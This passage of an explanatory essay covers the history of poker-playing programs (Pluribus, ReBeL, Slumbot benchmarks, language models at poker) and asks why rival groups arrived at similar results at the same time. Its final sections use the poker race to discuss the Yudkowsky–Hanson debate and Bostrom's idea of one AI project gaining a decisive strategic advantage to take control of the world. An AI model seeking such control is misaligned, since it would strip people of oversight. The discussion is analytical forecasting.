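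Pluribus also comes out ahead only after the AIVAT adjustment. Without it, Pluribus lost 70 mbb/game. Brown and Sandholm list the humans' results after a simpler adjustment, which corrects only for the private cards everyone received. Weighted by the number of hands each person played, these results imply that Pluribus lost about 73 mbb/game. AIVAT is much more precise than either measure, so its estimate deserves more weight. The players completed 13 hands beyond the agreed 10,000, which Brown and Sandholm correctly left out. Including them would have raised the AIVAT win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game.

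The experiment against five copies of Pluribus gives a clearer result, with an interval that excludes zero. But five players using the same strategy may have an advantage over a sixth who does not. In the heads-or-tails game, the player who chose at random lost only because the other two had settled on the same equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm point out that the copies could not collude deliberately, because Pluribus does not know who its opponents are and never adapts to them, but similar strategies could still give the copies an accidental advantage. The experiment with five humans at the table is a better test of whether Pluribus could win in an ordinary game, although its evidence is weaker.

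The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. Pluribus was ahead in both, against different people, and any accidental advantage of this kind would have favoured the humans when five of them were at the table. If the experiments are treated as independent tests of whether Pluribus plays better than professionals, the combined result is about 2.9 standard errors above zero, with a one-tailed p-value of about 0.002. Pluribus was therefore probably better than the people it played, but the size of its advantage is much less certain.

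Brown and Sandholm also argue that Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days suggest that the humans could not find weaknesses to exploit, but the data are too noisy to provide much evidence of this. If the standard error over 10,000 hands is 25, the standard error on the difference between the first and second halves is about 50. The humans could have wiped out Pluribus's advantage in the second half without the change being statistically significant. They also had far less time to study the program than Libratus's opponents, who played 120,000 hands.

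Another reservation is about who played, which Carnegie Mellon had also questioned in DeepStack's trial. The four players from the Libratus match specialized in heads-up play, not necessarily in the six-player game. Participation was uneven: one person played 9,121 of the 10,000 hands and another only 488. Brown and Sandholm list the totals without names, so these four could have played anywhere from 8% to 59% of the human hands. Brown and Sandholm describe Elias as an elite player in this form of the game. But the experiments do not show how many of the other opponents specialized in six-player tables, so they do not establish that Pluribus is superhuman in the strict sense.

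### Published responses and the unreleased code

*Science* published a commentary by Blair and Saffidine in the same issue as the Pluribus paper. The most direct later check on the statistics is a 2026 paper on AIVAT, in which Kim and Sandholm accept the original results. Sandholm was also an author of the Pluribus paper, so this support is informed but not independent.

Outsiders cannot easily test Pluribus because Brown and Sandholm did not release its code. They argued that the risk to commercial poker outweighed the benefits, and published pseudocode and data instead. They also disclosed that they both owned shares in two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, that held exclusive licences to earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory. That code makes up most of Pluribus.

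Pluribus needs so little hardware that the concern about online poker is reasonable, but keeping the code private also prevented other researchers from looking for strategies that beat it. DeepStack's creators had at least reported such a search, using local best response, while the only evidence for Pluribus is its results against 15 people.

### Rivals in multiplayer poker

Researchers at Alberta had worked on poker with more than two players for years. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ran a three-player event alongside its two heads-up games, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, which was written by a member of the Alberta team. Richard Gibson's 2014 Alberta thesis covered the development of champion multiplayer programs. Brown and Sandholm cite it for the proof that CFR eliminates dominated actions and as evidence that self-play can work reasonably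 well with more than two players.

The three-player event was a limit hold'em competition between programs. Success there was not comparable to Pluribus's, because the game had fixed bet sizes and half as many players as Pluribus's, and beating other programs is a much lower standard than beating professionals. Dengler, in *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*, writes that programs were already dominant at two- and three-player poker, whereas Brown and Sandholm say that all earlier breakthroughs involved only two players.

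The neural networks in Alberta's DeepStack take two players' ranges as inputs, so a six-player version would have needed up to six ranges and many more solved situations to learn from. Brown and Sandholm thought this approach might not be feasible for six-player poker. They were competitors, but the amount of computing DeepStack needed for two players makes their view plausible.

Facebook AI called Pluribus the first program to beat top human players in a complex game with more than two players or two teams. The mention of teams excludes games such as Dota 2, in which two teams of five compete. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *No limit* also calls the win a first, and quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius, who was not involved in the project, as saying that going from two players to six is "actually a big deal".

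Carnegie Mellon and Facebook therefore have a good claim to have been first at the six-player game, and no known rival result was as close to theirs as DeepStack's had been to Libratus's. It is harder to say how far ahead they were in July 2019, because a group with a strong but untested six-player program would have had little to announce. Testing one against professionals cost far more than the $144 spent computing Pluribus's blueprint.

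## Which programs matched these results, 2018–2026

Only one later program, ReBeL, appears to have a published win over a leading heads-up specialist. Facebook researchers presented it in July 2020, three and a half years after Libratus's match. Other developers mostly tested their programs against other programs. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Pluribus's six-player test.

### ReBeL and public beliefs

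In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues wanted a program to learn poker the way AlphaZero had learned chess and Go, by combining search with self-play. AlphaZero needs a value for each position, but the value of a poker position depends on both players' ranges, so their program, ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), includes the ranges in the position.

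In a simple card game, each player receives one card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call and raise with each possible card, which takes 3 × 52 = 156 numbers. The referee looks at the player's card and draws an action from the probabilities announced for it. If a player announces that they would raise with every ace and no other card, and the referee raises, everyone knows that the card is an ace.

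If the players know each other's strategies, this version is strategically identical to the ordinary game, but neither player knows anything that the other doesn't. A position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player could hold. Brown and colleagues call this a *public belief state*. In hold'em before the flop, it contains 2 × 1,326 = 2,652 probabilities.

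In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single equilibrium value, just as a chess position does. ReBeL's network learns more detailed values, one for each hand each player could hold, because CFR needs them where the search stops. DeepStack's networks served the same purpose, and ReBeL's differs mainly in how it learns.

### Learning from self-play instead of random situations

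DeepStack's team trained its networks on situations with randomly generated ranges. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random, since most of the resulting positions would never come up in a game. ReBeL finds its training situations by playing against itself:

1. It starts at the beginning of a hand, with every pair of cards equally likely.
2. It searches a limited number of actions ahead with CFR. On each iteration, the value network estimates what each hand is worth at the search limit, given the ranges that the current strategies imply.
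3. It averages each hand's value at the start of the search over all the iterations, and adds the averages to the network's training data.
4. It picks one iteration at random and follows that iteration's strategies to a position at the search limit. One of the players sometimes acts at random, so that the network also sees unusual situations.
5. It searches again from that position, and continues until the hand ends.

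The network's first estimates are useless, but searches near the end of a hand reach the showdown and use real results. The network can learn those values first, and searches later in training use them to estimate values for earlier rounds. DeepStack's team had set this order manually by training the turn network before the flop network.

The random choice in step 4 matters because the search uses the network on every iteration, including early ones with poor strategies. If ReBeL trained only on positions from the final strategy, the network's values could be badly wrong for the ranges that come up in earlier iterations. Brown and colleagues proved that with T iterations per search, the error in the values is at most C/√T for any situation that could arise in play, where C depends on the game. The proof assumes an idealized network that stores the latest value for every situation exactly.

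In a simplified hold'em in which both players check or call until the turn, a network trained by self-play produced a strategy about as exploitable as one from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. DeepStack's networks were also trained on random ranges, but its team had made the task easier with knowledge of poker, so this result doesn't mean those networks were useless.

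### A random iteration during play

A program can calculate both players' ranges exactly when it plays itself, but it does not know a human opponent's strategy. Unsafe search relies on the program's estimate of that strategy, and can go wrong even if the estimate is almost perfect.

In the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, the program, playing second, might compute that the first player chooses rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%, which is almost exactly the equilibrium. Always choosing paper is then a best reply, though it does only slightly better than the equilibrium strategy. But an opponent who can predict this will always choose scissors and win 2 chips a game.

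ReBeL instead picks a random iteration of its search and assumes that both players have followed that iteration's strategies. It may choose paper with certainty if it picks one iteration and rock with certainty if it picks another. That is harmless if it chooses rock 40% of the time overall, because the opponent cannot know which iteration it picked. Brown and colleagues proved that, when the value network is accurate, this method approximates an equilibrium on average without the extra constraints that earlier safe methods placed on the search.

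ReBeL still used some knowledge of poker. It considered at most nine actions at a time, based on typical bet sizes, and if an opponent made a different bet, it added that bet to the search. Generating its training data took up to 128 machines with eight graphics cards each, whereas DeepStack's team had used 20 graphics cards to solve its flop situations.

### ReBeL against Dong Kim

Dong Kim, who had lost the least of Libratus's four opponents, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL and lost by 165 mbb/game after the AIVAT adjustment, with a standard error of 69. The 95% interval runs from about 30 to 300, so ReBeL's win is statistically significant, but its true advantage could have been small.

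Brown and colleagues call this superhuman performance. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus, which played 16 times as many hands in beating four specialists. The result also does not show that ReBeL was the stronger program. Libratus had beaten Kim by a smaller margin, 29 mbb/game, but with a standard error of 78, so the two results differ by only about 1.3 standard errors.

In tests against other programs, ReBeL did better than DeepStack but worse than Libratus. Local best response (LBR) lost 881 mbb/game to ReBeL when it could make pot-sized and all-in bets on the turn and river, compared with 383 against DeepStack. But ReBeL beat Baby Tartanian8 by only 9 ± 4 mbb/game, while Libratus had beaten it by 63 ± 14 (both with one standard error). Neither test can show which program is closest to an equilibrium.

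### Slumbot as the common opponent

Matches against people became rare after 2019. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the cost, since leading professionals expect to be paid what they could earn at high stakes, and a match has to last for weeks for skill to outweigh luck. The annual computer competition ended in 2018 because its limits on computation no longer suited programs that search during play.

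Slumbot, which Eric Jackson wrote alone, was the last champion. In 2021, Jackson opened a public interface for playing against it, and Slumbot became the usual benchmark. It does not search during play, and beating it is a much lower standard than beating specialists.

Several kinds of program have met this lower standard. *Student of Games* (2021) presents an algorithm, first called Player of Games, that extends ReBeL's combination of search and self-play to chess, Go and the board game Scotland Yard as well as poker. Its 13 authors include six of DeepStack's creators, most of them then at DeepMind. The algorithm beat the strongest openly available heads-up program but did not play professionals. Some reference lists date the paper to 2023, when a journal published it.

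Other programs did not use search. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes a program that learns to choose actions directly through reinforcement learning, and AlphaHoldem took the same approach in 2022. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VRPO, a program that trained for 63 hours on four graphics cards and then played a million hands against the 2022 version of Slumbot. It won 33 ± 19 mbb/game, which the paper says is not decisive.

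MMPO, from *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), learns its own bet sizes instead of choosing from a fixed list. After four days of training, it played 900,000 hands against Slumbot without a clear winner.

The best-documented commercial program is GTO Wizard AI, owned by a company that sells poker training. It combines search during play with networks trained through self-play. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, say that in 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands.

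| Program | Year | Method | Result against Slumbot (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremus | 2020 | Search, networks trained on random situations | 176 ± 44 |
| ReBeL | 2020 | Search, networks trained by self-play | 45 ± 5 |
| DecisionHoldem | 2021 | Blueprint and search | more than 730 |
| GTO Wizard AI | 2022 | Search, networks trained by self-play | 194 ± 41 |
| VRPO | 2026 | Trained network without search | 33 ± 19 |
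| MMPO | 2026 | Trained network | 13.5 ± 36.7 |

The programs did not all face the same version of Slumbot, so small differences in the table mean little. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) reports an unusually large win over about 20,000 hands, roughly what Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand. If the results varied as much from hand to hand as DeepStack's, the standard error would be about 170 mbb/game, and luck alone would not explain the gap between DecisionHoldem and the rest. The program may have exploited a particular weakness in Slumbot, but the result needs independent replication.

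GTO Wizard's program beat Slumbot without facing any human players, so the result doesn't support GTO Wizard's claim that the program is superhuman. It also doesn't support the claim that the program is the strongest at no-limit hold'em, because Supremus had beaten Slumbot by nearly the same margin two years earlier.

### How long the heads-up results stood

If the standard is beating a leading specialist, no program matched Libratus's result of January 30, 2017 until July 2020. The program that did came from a team led by Noam Brown, who created Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm. No team without Brown or Sandholm seems to have published such a win in the nine years since the Pittsburgh match.

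Programs matched these results sooner if beating a leading program is enough. Modicum beat one narrowly in 2018 and Supremus beat one by a wide margin in 2020, but Brown, one of Libratus's two creators, worked on both. Student of Games, whose team included neither creator, won nearly five years after Libratus's match.

These gaps are based on when tests were published, and somebody might have been able to pass one earlier. Supremus's win over Slumbot suggests that DeepStack's creators might have beaten specialists in 2017 if they had improved their networks and arranged a match. Later developers also had to rebuild much of the earlier work. *OpenHoldem* notes that DeepStack's creators released teaching code only for Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game, and not the code or networks for the full game. Facebook withheld ReBeL's poker code because the program could adapt to any stack or bet size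 within seconds, which would have made it useful for cheating.

### The six-player game since Pluribus

*SpinGPT* (2025) reviews earlier poker programs and describes Pluribus as the first to surpass human experts in games with more than two players. It names no later program that did the same. By October 2026, more than seven years after Pluribus's result, no one had published a repeat of it against elite professionals.

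This is weak evidence that the result is hard to match, because a group that could build an equally strong program would still have to pay for the professionals and would get less attention than the first group to beat them. When Pluribus appeared, Brown did tell Fortune (2019) that six-player poker was a harder challenge than the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

Provost and colleagues say that GTO Wizard AI can also play at tables with several players and in tournaments. GTO Wizard's public benchmark covers only the heads-up game, so it does not test the company's claim.

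### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

General-purpose language models, such as those in the GPT and Claude series, learn mainly from text and not from playing poker. Provost and colleagues had 14 of them each play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit against GTO Wizard AI. The models received a written description of each hand and could not use a solver or calculator. All of them lost, even after an AIVAT adjustment for luck.

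In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same opponent in April and May 2026. They also gave some of them written advice from experienced players. The table shows selected results in mbb/game with one standard error.

| Player | Unaided | With PokerSkill's advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 ± 30 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
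| GPT-5.4 | −178 ± 37 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 29 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | | −132 ± 19 |

GPT-4 did worse than a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much but still made basic errors. It misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. It also reraised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what it held.

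PokerSkill is designed to prevent such errors. A conventional program describes the board, the strength of the hand and the betting so far, and selects the relevant advice from a library that covers about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. The program also limits how much the language model should bet or call with each class of hand. For example, it might allow two rounds of betting with a strong pair and none with a weaker one. The language model chooses among the remaining actions. It cannot consult a solver, although the human experts who wrote the advice had learned from solvers.

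GPT-5.5 lost 75 mbb/game less with this help, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. Opus 4.7 lost 83 mbb/game less, but that difference was only 1.2 standard errors. The strength of the evidence for Opus 4.6 depends on which paper's error is used. Li and colleagues quote its unaided result with an error of ± 44, about half the error that Provost and colleagues reported.

Li and colleagues describe the assisted models as expert-level and note that they lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. Neither comparison establishes much, because no professional has a published score on this benchmark and the models did not play Slumbot directly. PokerSkill's fixed rules, without a language model, also lost less than Slumbot.

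The benchmark also misses some mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. A player can bluff far too often or too rarely without losing to it, as long as an equilibrium player would sometimes take each of the same actions. Provost and colleagues think language models are probably highly exploitable in this way, so an opponent who looked for patterns could win more from them than the table shows.

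In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* still claimed that no language model had won. That says nothing about models released later.

### Language models against each other

The only published rankings of the newest models compare them with other language models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranked 28 models at heads-up no-limit. GPT-6 Astra came first with an Elo rating of 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 417 and GPT-5.5 at 412. The 95% intervals of these three overlap, so Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Elo ratings depend only on results within the group, so the ranking does not show whether Astra would beat a professional or GTO Wizard AI, which clearly beat GPT-5.5 when the model played unaided.

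Google announced a similar contest on Kaggle, its data-science platform, in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), with a final leaderboard due on February 4. According to *Game Arena* (2026), each pair of models plays 20,000 hands with stacks of 100 big blinds. This total includes a replay of each deal with the seats swapped. The models see each other's cards after every hand, even after a fold, so they can learn an opponent's habits over each run of 100 hands. This tests adaptation, which DeepStack and Libratus deliberately avoided, but it gives the models information they would not have in ordinary poker.

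If results varied as much from hand to hand as in Libratus's match, which also used mirrored deals, the standard error for one pair of models would be about 40 × √6 ≈ 98 mbb/game. Shorter stacks should reduce this error, but the results for a single pair could still fail to show an edge that professionals would consider sizable.

*Poker Arena* (2026) reports a much smaller contest, in which seven models played 1,000 hands at one table. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, finishing about three standard errors above zero, and Kimi K2 lost the most. The other five models' results were too close to rank.

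### A planned final against professionals

A separate event, also called Poker Arena, came closer to a new test against people. Its organiser, dev.fun (2026), opened six-player tables to computer programs on June 3, 2026, and reported more than 30,000 registered entrants and 1.2 million hands in the first week. The best programs were to play the well-known professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates at the end of the month.

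No report of the outcome seems to have appeared. In late July, dev.fun's *The Sandbox*, a guide for entrants, still listed a seat against the two as a prize, so the organisers may have postponed the final.

Even a winning entry might owe little to a language model, because some entrants could use solvers and the heads-up ladder also accepted conventional poker programs. One of the event's benchmarks also uses 500 or 5,000 hands without adjusting for luck, according to dev.fun's *The benchmark lane*. If results varied as much from hand to hand as DeepStack's did, even 5,000 hands would leave a standard error of about 340 mbb/game, nearly seven times a good professional's edge, although the event's shorter stacks should make the error somewhat smaller.

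## Why the two groups arrived together, and what it says about one project's lead

DeepStack and Libratus finished their trials 49 days apart, after the universities that built them had each worked on poker for more than a decade. The two groups read each other's papers, entered the same competition, shared some researchers and ran their calculations on public supercomputers. These links explain why the programs were so similar, but they explain less about the timing.

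### Methods from the open literature

Many of Libratus's algorithms came from Alberta. The program computed its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR and solved subgames with CFR+. Brown and Sandholm sped up CFR+ by tracking every hand the opponent could hold instead of dealing one at random, citing a 2011 paper by Michael Johanson, Kevin Waugh, Michael Bowling and Martin Zinkevich. Their safe subgame solving built on Alberta's re-solving and the max-margin method that Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues published in 2016.

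The Alberta group borrowed less from Carnegie Mellon. DeepStack groups similar hands using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and Moravčík and colleagues cite papers on grouping hands from both universities. But much of Carnegie Mellon's earlier work dealt with abstraction and rounding bets that weren't in the program's game tree, and the Alberta group designed DeepStack to avoid that rounding altogether.

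Anyone could read these papers, so they cannot be the whole explanation. In their paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm write that every competitive hold'em program for at least six years had used some version of CFR. Eric Jackson, who wrote Slumbot, published work on subgame solving in 2014, but Slumbot has no published win over professionals.

A specific problem that both groups faced better explains the timing. Early safe methods of solving a subgame had done worse in actual play than unsafe ones, and both groups found similar ways to improve the safe methods. Two strong groups working on the same problem from the same starting point could well finish within a year or two of each other, but that doesn't explain why the gap was only seven weeks.

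### A common game and common opponents

Both groups had the same target because they both used the Annual Computer Poker Competition's version of the game. DeepStack's human opponents played through an interface that Dustin Morrill, one of DeepStack's creators, had written for the competition.

Entrants could also test their programs against every other competition program, according to Brown and Sandholm, who based most of Libratus's bet sizes on those that leading entries used. But ordinary matches do not reveal the probabilities that Alberta's local best response test needs.

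The competition helps explain why both groups chose this game and could measure their progress at it, but not why both turned to search during play. Programs that relied mostly on stored strategies kept winning the competition, and there was no competition in 2015, when the two groups would have been looking for something better than Claudico's approach.

### Researchers with ties to both universities

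Michael Bowling, who led the DeepStack project, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. In his thesis, *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (Bowling, 2003), he lists Tuomas Sandholm as a member of his committee and thanks both Sandholm and Martin Zinkevich for their help. The thesis is about programs that learn while their opponents are also learning. Bowling tested his methods on rock-paper-scissors, the card game Goofspiel and robot soccer, but not on poker.

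Zinkevich also moved from Carnegie Mellon to Alberta. Zinkevich's *All Publications* lists a 2004 doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, a 2004 paper with Sandholm on learning people's preferences by asking them questions, and a 2006 paper with Bowling. In 2007, Zinkevich was the first author of the Alberta paper that introduced CFR.

Kevin Waugh is the strongest link, because he worked on poker with both groups. He completed a master's degree at Alberta in 2009 with the thesis *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*. That same year, while at Carnegie Mellon, he wrote *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games* with Bard and Bowling of Alberta. He also worked with Sandholm's group, writing *Strategy Purification and Thresholding* with Ganzfried and Sandholm. It covers ways to adjust a stored strategy before using it in the full game, including the removal of low-probability actions, which Claudico later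 used. Waugh later helped create DeepStack.

The two groups stayed on friendly terms. In his Alberta doctoral thesis, Johanson (2016), another of DeepStack's creators, thanks Brown, Sandholm and Ganzfried as "poker research colleagues". They also shared some unpublished results, such as the disappointing early tests of re-solving.

Each group therefore probably knew roughly what the other was working on. But there is no evidence that anyone carried the decisive technique from one university to the other. Bowling and Zinkevich had finished their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon before CFR existed. Waugh could have passed on more recent ideas, but his joint papers from this period were about strategies computed in advance, and both groups say they developed their search methods independently.

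### Public computing in unequal amounts

Public money paid for much of the computing on both sides. The US National Science Foundation provided $17.2 million for Bridges, the supercomputer that Libratus used, and researchers could use it free for open research, according to Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* (2017). John Urbanic, a specialist at the centre, helped Sandholm and Brown speed up their code. DeepStack used machines from Compute Canada and Calcul Québec, and its funders included Canada's research council for science and engineering, Alberta's innovation agency and IBM.

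Equal computing power cannot explain why the two groups arrived at nearly the same time, because Libratus used far more than DeepStack. The day after the match, the Pittsburgh centre put Libratus's use at 19 million core hours. The final total was about 25 million, some 16 times what the training data for DeepStack's turn network required. The DeepStack figure leaves out experiments and the work done on graphics cards, but Libratus's abstraction and blueprint alone took about four times that figure.

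New hardware helps explain why Carnegie Mellon was ready by January 2017 but not in 2015. Claudico had run on an older machine, Blacklight, which the Pittsburgh centre retired in August 2015. Bridges was 33 times as fast and had eight and a half times the memory, according to TOP500's *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker*. Sandholm told the site that his team was "pushing on the supercomputing like crazy".

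But better methods soon reduced the need for such machines. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* quotes Brown on the low cost of Pluribus: "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap."

### How much could be coincidence

A gap of 49 days is less surprising than it looks. Suppose both groups were going to succeed at some point in the same three years, and that every date was equally likely for each. The chance that they would finish within 49 days of each other is

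1 − (1 − 49/1,095)² ≈ 9%.

If the window is 20 months, the time between Claudico's loss and Libratus's win, the chance rises to about 15%. The shared background can plausibly explain why both groups succeeded within the same few years, and luck can explain much of the rest. The groups also chose when to hold their trials, and a group that suspected its rival was close would have had a reason to hurry, though there is no evidence that either did.

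### Restricted code and departing researchers

The Carnegie Mellon team withheld Libratus's code, as it later did with Pluribus. Spice (2017) reports in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* that Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded, held an exclusive licence to the technology. The National Science Foundation and the US Army Research Office supported the research.

These restrictions came too late to affect how close together the two groups finished, but they could have slowed later rivals. Ryan Zarick and colleagues could rebuild most of DeepStack from its published description but had to find a substitute for the part its creators had left out.

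Carnegie Mellon's researchers could build Pluribus with code from their own laboratory that another group would have had to write from scratch. The Pittsburgh centre says that Brown and Sandholm "essentially started over" after Libratus, but they write in their paper that most of Pluribus's code came from Sandholm's laboratory. Both statements can be true if the search method was new but they reused much of the code around it.

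Companies also hired some of the leading researchers. Brown went to Facebook, where he led the work on ReBeL, and several of DeepStack's creators went to DeepMind. Some of the Alberta group already had industry ties in 2017. Moravčík and Schmid were on leave from IBM in Prague, and Johanson and Bowling had roles at Cogitai, an AI company.

These moves spread expertise to new organisations, but not necessarily to the whole field. Facebook hired Brown, who had already built a program that beat specialists. It then published ReBeL's method but kept the poker code private.

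### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a single project's lead

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that could improve its own design might use each improvement to find the next, all within a single project.

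He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each split atom causes more than one further split on average. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, the average was about 1.0006. Over 10,000 rounds, that multiplies the reaction by about 400, while an average of 0.9994 would shrink it to about 1/400 of its starting size. Similarly, a small advance might push one project past the point where its AI's improvements sustain themselves, while a rival just behind stayed below it. Yudkowsky thought the resulting rise could take weeks or even hours, leaving rivals little time to copy the advance. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily share what they had learned.

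Hanson replied that growth usually comes from many small innovations in many places. Other people copy, buy or build on them, so innovators rarely keep most of the benefit. Farming and industry made economies grow much faster, and the places that adopted them early gained the most, but the methods spread.

He also imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools were unusually good at making better tools. Real companies constantly use their tools to improve their tools without taking over the economy, so he wanted a specific reason to think an AI project would be different. He expected projects that shared their work to do better than one that kept to itself.

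### Bostrom on how large a lead would be decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when a lead would give one project a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough to take complete control of the world. His answer depends on how the lead compares with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts, so a lead of a few months is enough. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever have a large enough lead. A takeoff of intermediate length could have either outcome. Bostrom compares these periods with the gaps in earlier technology races. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United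 States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

The 49 days between the poker trials can illustrate why the speed of progress matters. Suppose two projects follow the same path 49 days apart. The leader is always about 10% ahead if capability doubles every year, but 2⁷ = 128 times as capable if it doubles every week.

None of the three made a forecast about poker in these works, so the poker results are only an example to compare with their general arguments. Bostrom includes poker in a table of how well programs play various games, but he does not predict who would win or by how much.

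### Poker as a case of close rivals

The history of DeepStack and Libratus fits Hanson's account well. Ideas spread through papers, a shared competition and people who had worked at both universities. Carnegie Mellon had far more computing power, but Alberta beat professionals first. The two groups developed similar search methods independently, which suggests that other strong groups could have done the same by 2016. If so, neither group would have gained much time by keeping its method secret.

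The two groups arrived together only if DeepStack's win counts as roughly the same achievement as Libratus's. If the milestone is beating leading specialists, only Libratus's group had reached it by the end of January 2017.

It also assumes that AI projects with more at stake would be as open as the poker researchers were. Both poker groups published their methods, but neither released the code for its full program, and Carnegie Mellon cited commercial poker as its reason. A project that expected its lead to be decisive would have a much stronger reason for secrecy. Poker may also be unrepresentative, because the case is interesting partly because the two results came so close together. A fair test of Hanson's view would also count cases in which one group stayed ahead for years.

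### Poker as a case of one group ahead

Carnegie Mellon looks further ahead if only wins over the best players count. Libratus beat heads-up specialists in 2017, while DeepStack never faced a comparable group. Brown and Sandholm then won at six-player poker with Pluribus in 2019, when no rival was known to be close. Since then, no team without at least one of them has published a win over a leading heads-up specialist. By this standard, Carnegie Mellon was several years ahead, which is easy to miss because Alberta had an earlier win over less specialized players.

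This reading assumes that other groups have not published such wins because they could not achieve them. But the cost of a match may have deterred them, and Supremus's results suggest that DeepStack's approach could be improved considerably.

The lead also depended more on two researchers than on the project. When Brown left for Facebook, he took much of the expertise with him, so a rival could gain it by hiring one person.

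Yudkowsky expected the leader's progress to speed up and the gap to grow, so even a lead of many years would not be the kind he described. There is little sign of that in poker. ReBeL came three and a half years after Libratus but did worse against Baby Tartanian8. That is weak evidence about overall strength, but it does not suggest that the leading researchers were pulling further ahead.

### The missing feedback into research

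Both readings may take too much from poker, because a strong poker program does not help anyone build a better one. Libratus's self-improver comes closest to the feedback in Yudkowsky's argument, since it repaired the program's strategy overnight. But the repairs never raised its limit of three new bet sizes a night, or 57 over the match. If each night's repairs had instead doubled the number possible on the next, the total would have been

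3 × (2¹⁹ − 1) ≈ 1.6 million.

The larger advances came from people. Pluribus needed so much less computation because Brown and Sandholm developed new methods, not because Libratus was good at poker. Success did help the researchers by attracting money and job offers, but that kind of feedback is slow and exists in most fields.

In heads-up poker, further research also cannot improve a program's guaranteed result once the program plays an exact equilibrium strategy, so rivals can eventually catch up. The rules never change either, so a slower group can keep working on the same problem.

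The argument that poker is weak evidence about leads in AI depends on AI systems greatly speeding up the research that improves them, which Hanson disputed. If they speed it up only gradually, or if rivals have similar systems, progress might look more like it did in poker.

It also leaves out the period before the feedback begins. According to Bostrom, the outcome depends partly on how far ahead the leading project is when the takeoff starts. People would have done much of the research before then, as they did in poker, so the gap between the two poker groups is relevant to how large such a lead might be. But it is only one example, and the size of the gap depends on whether DeepStack's win counts as the same achievement as Libratus's.
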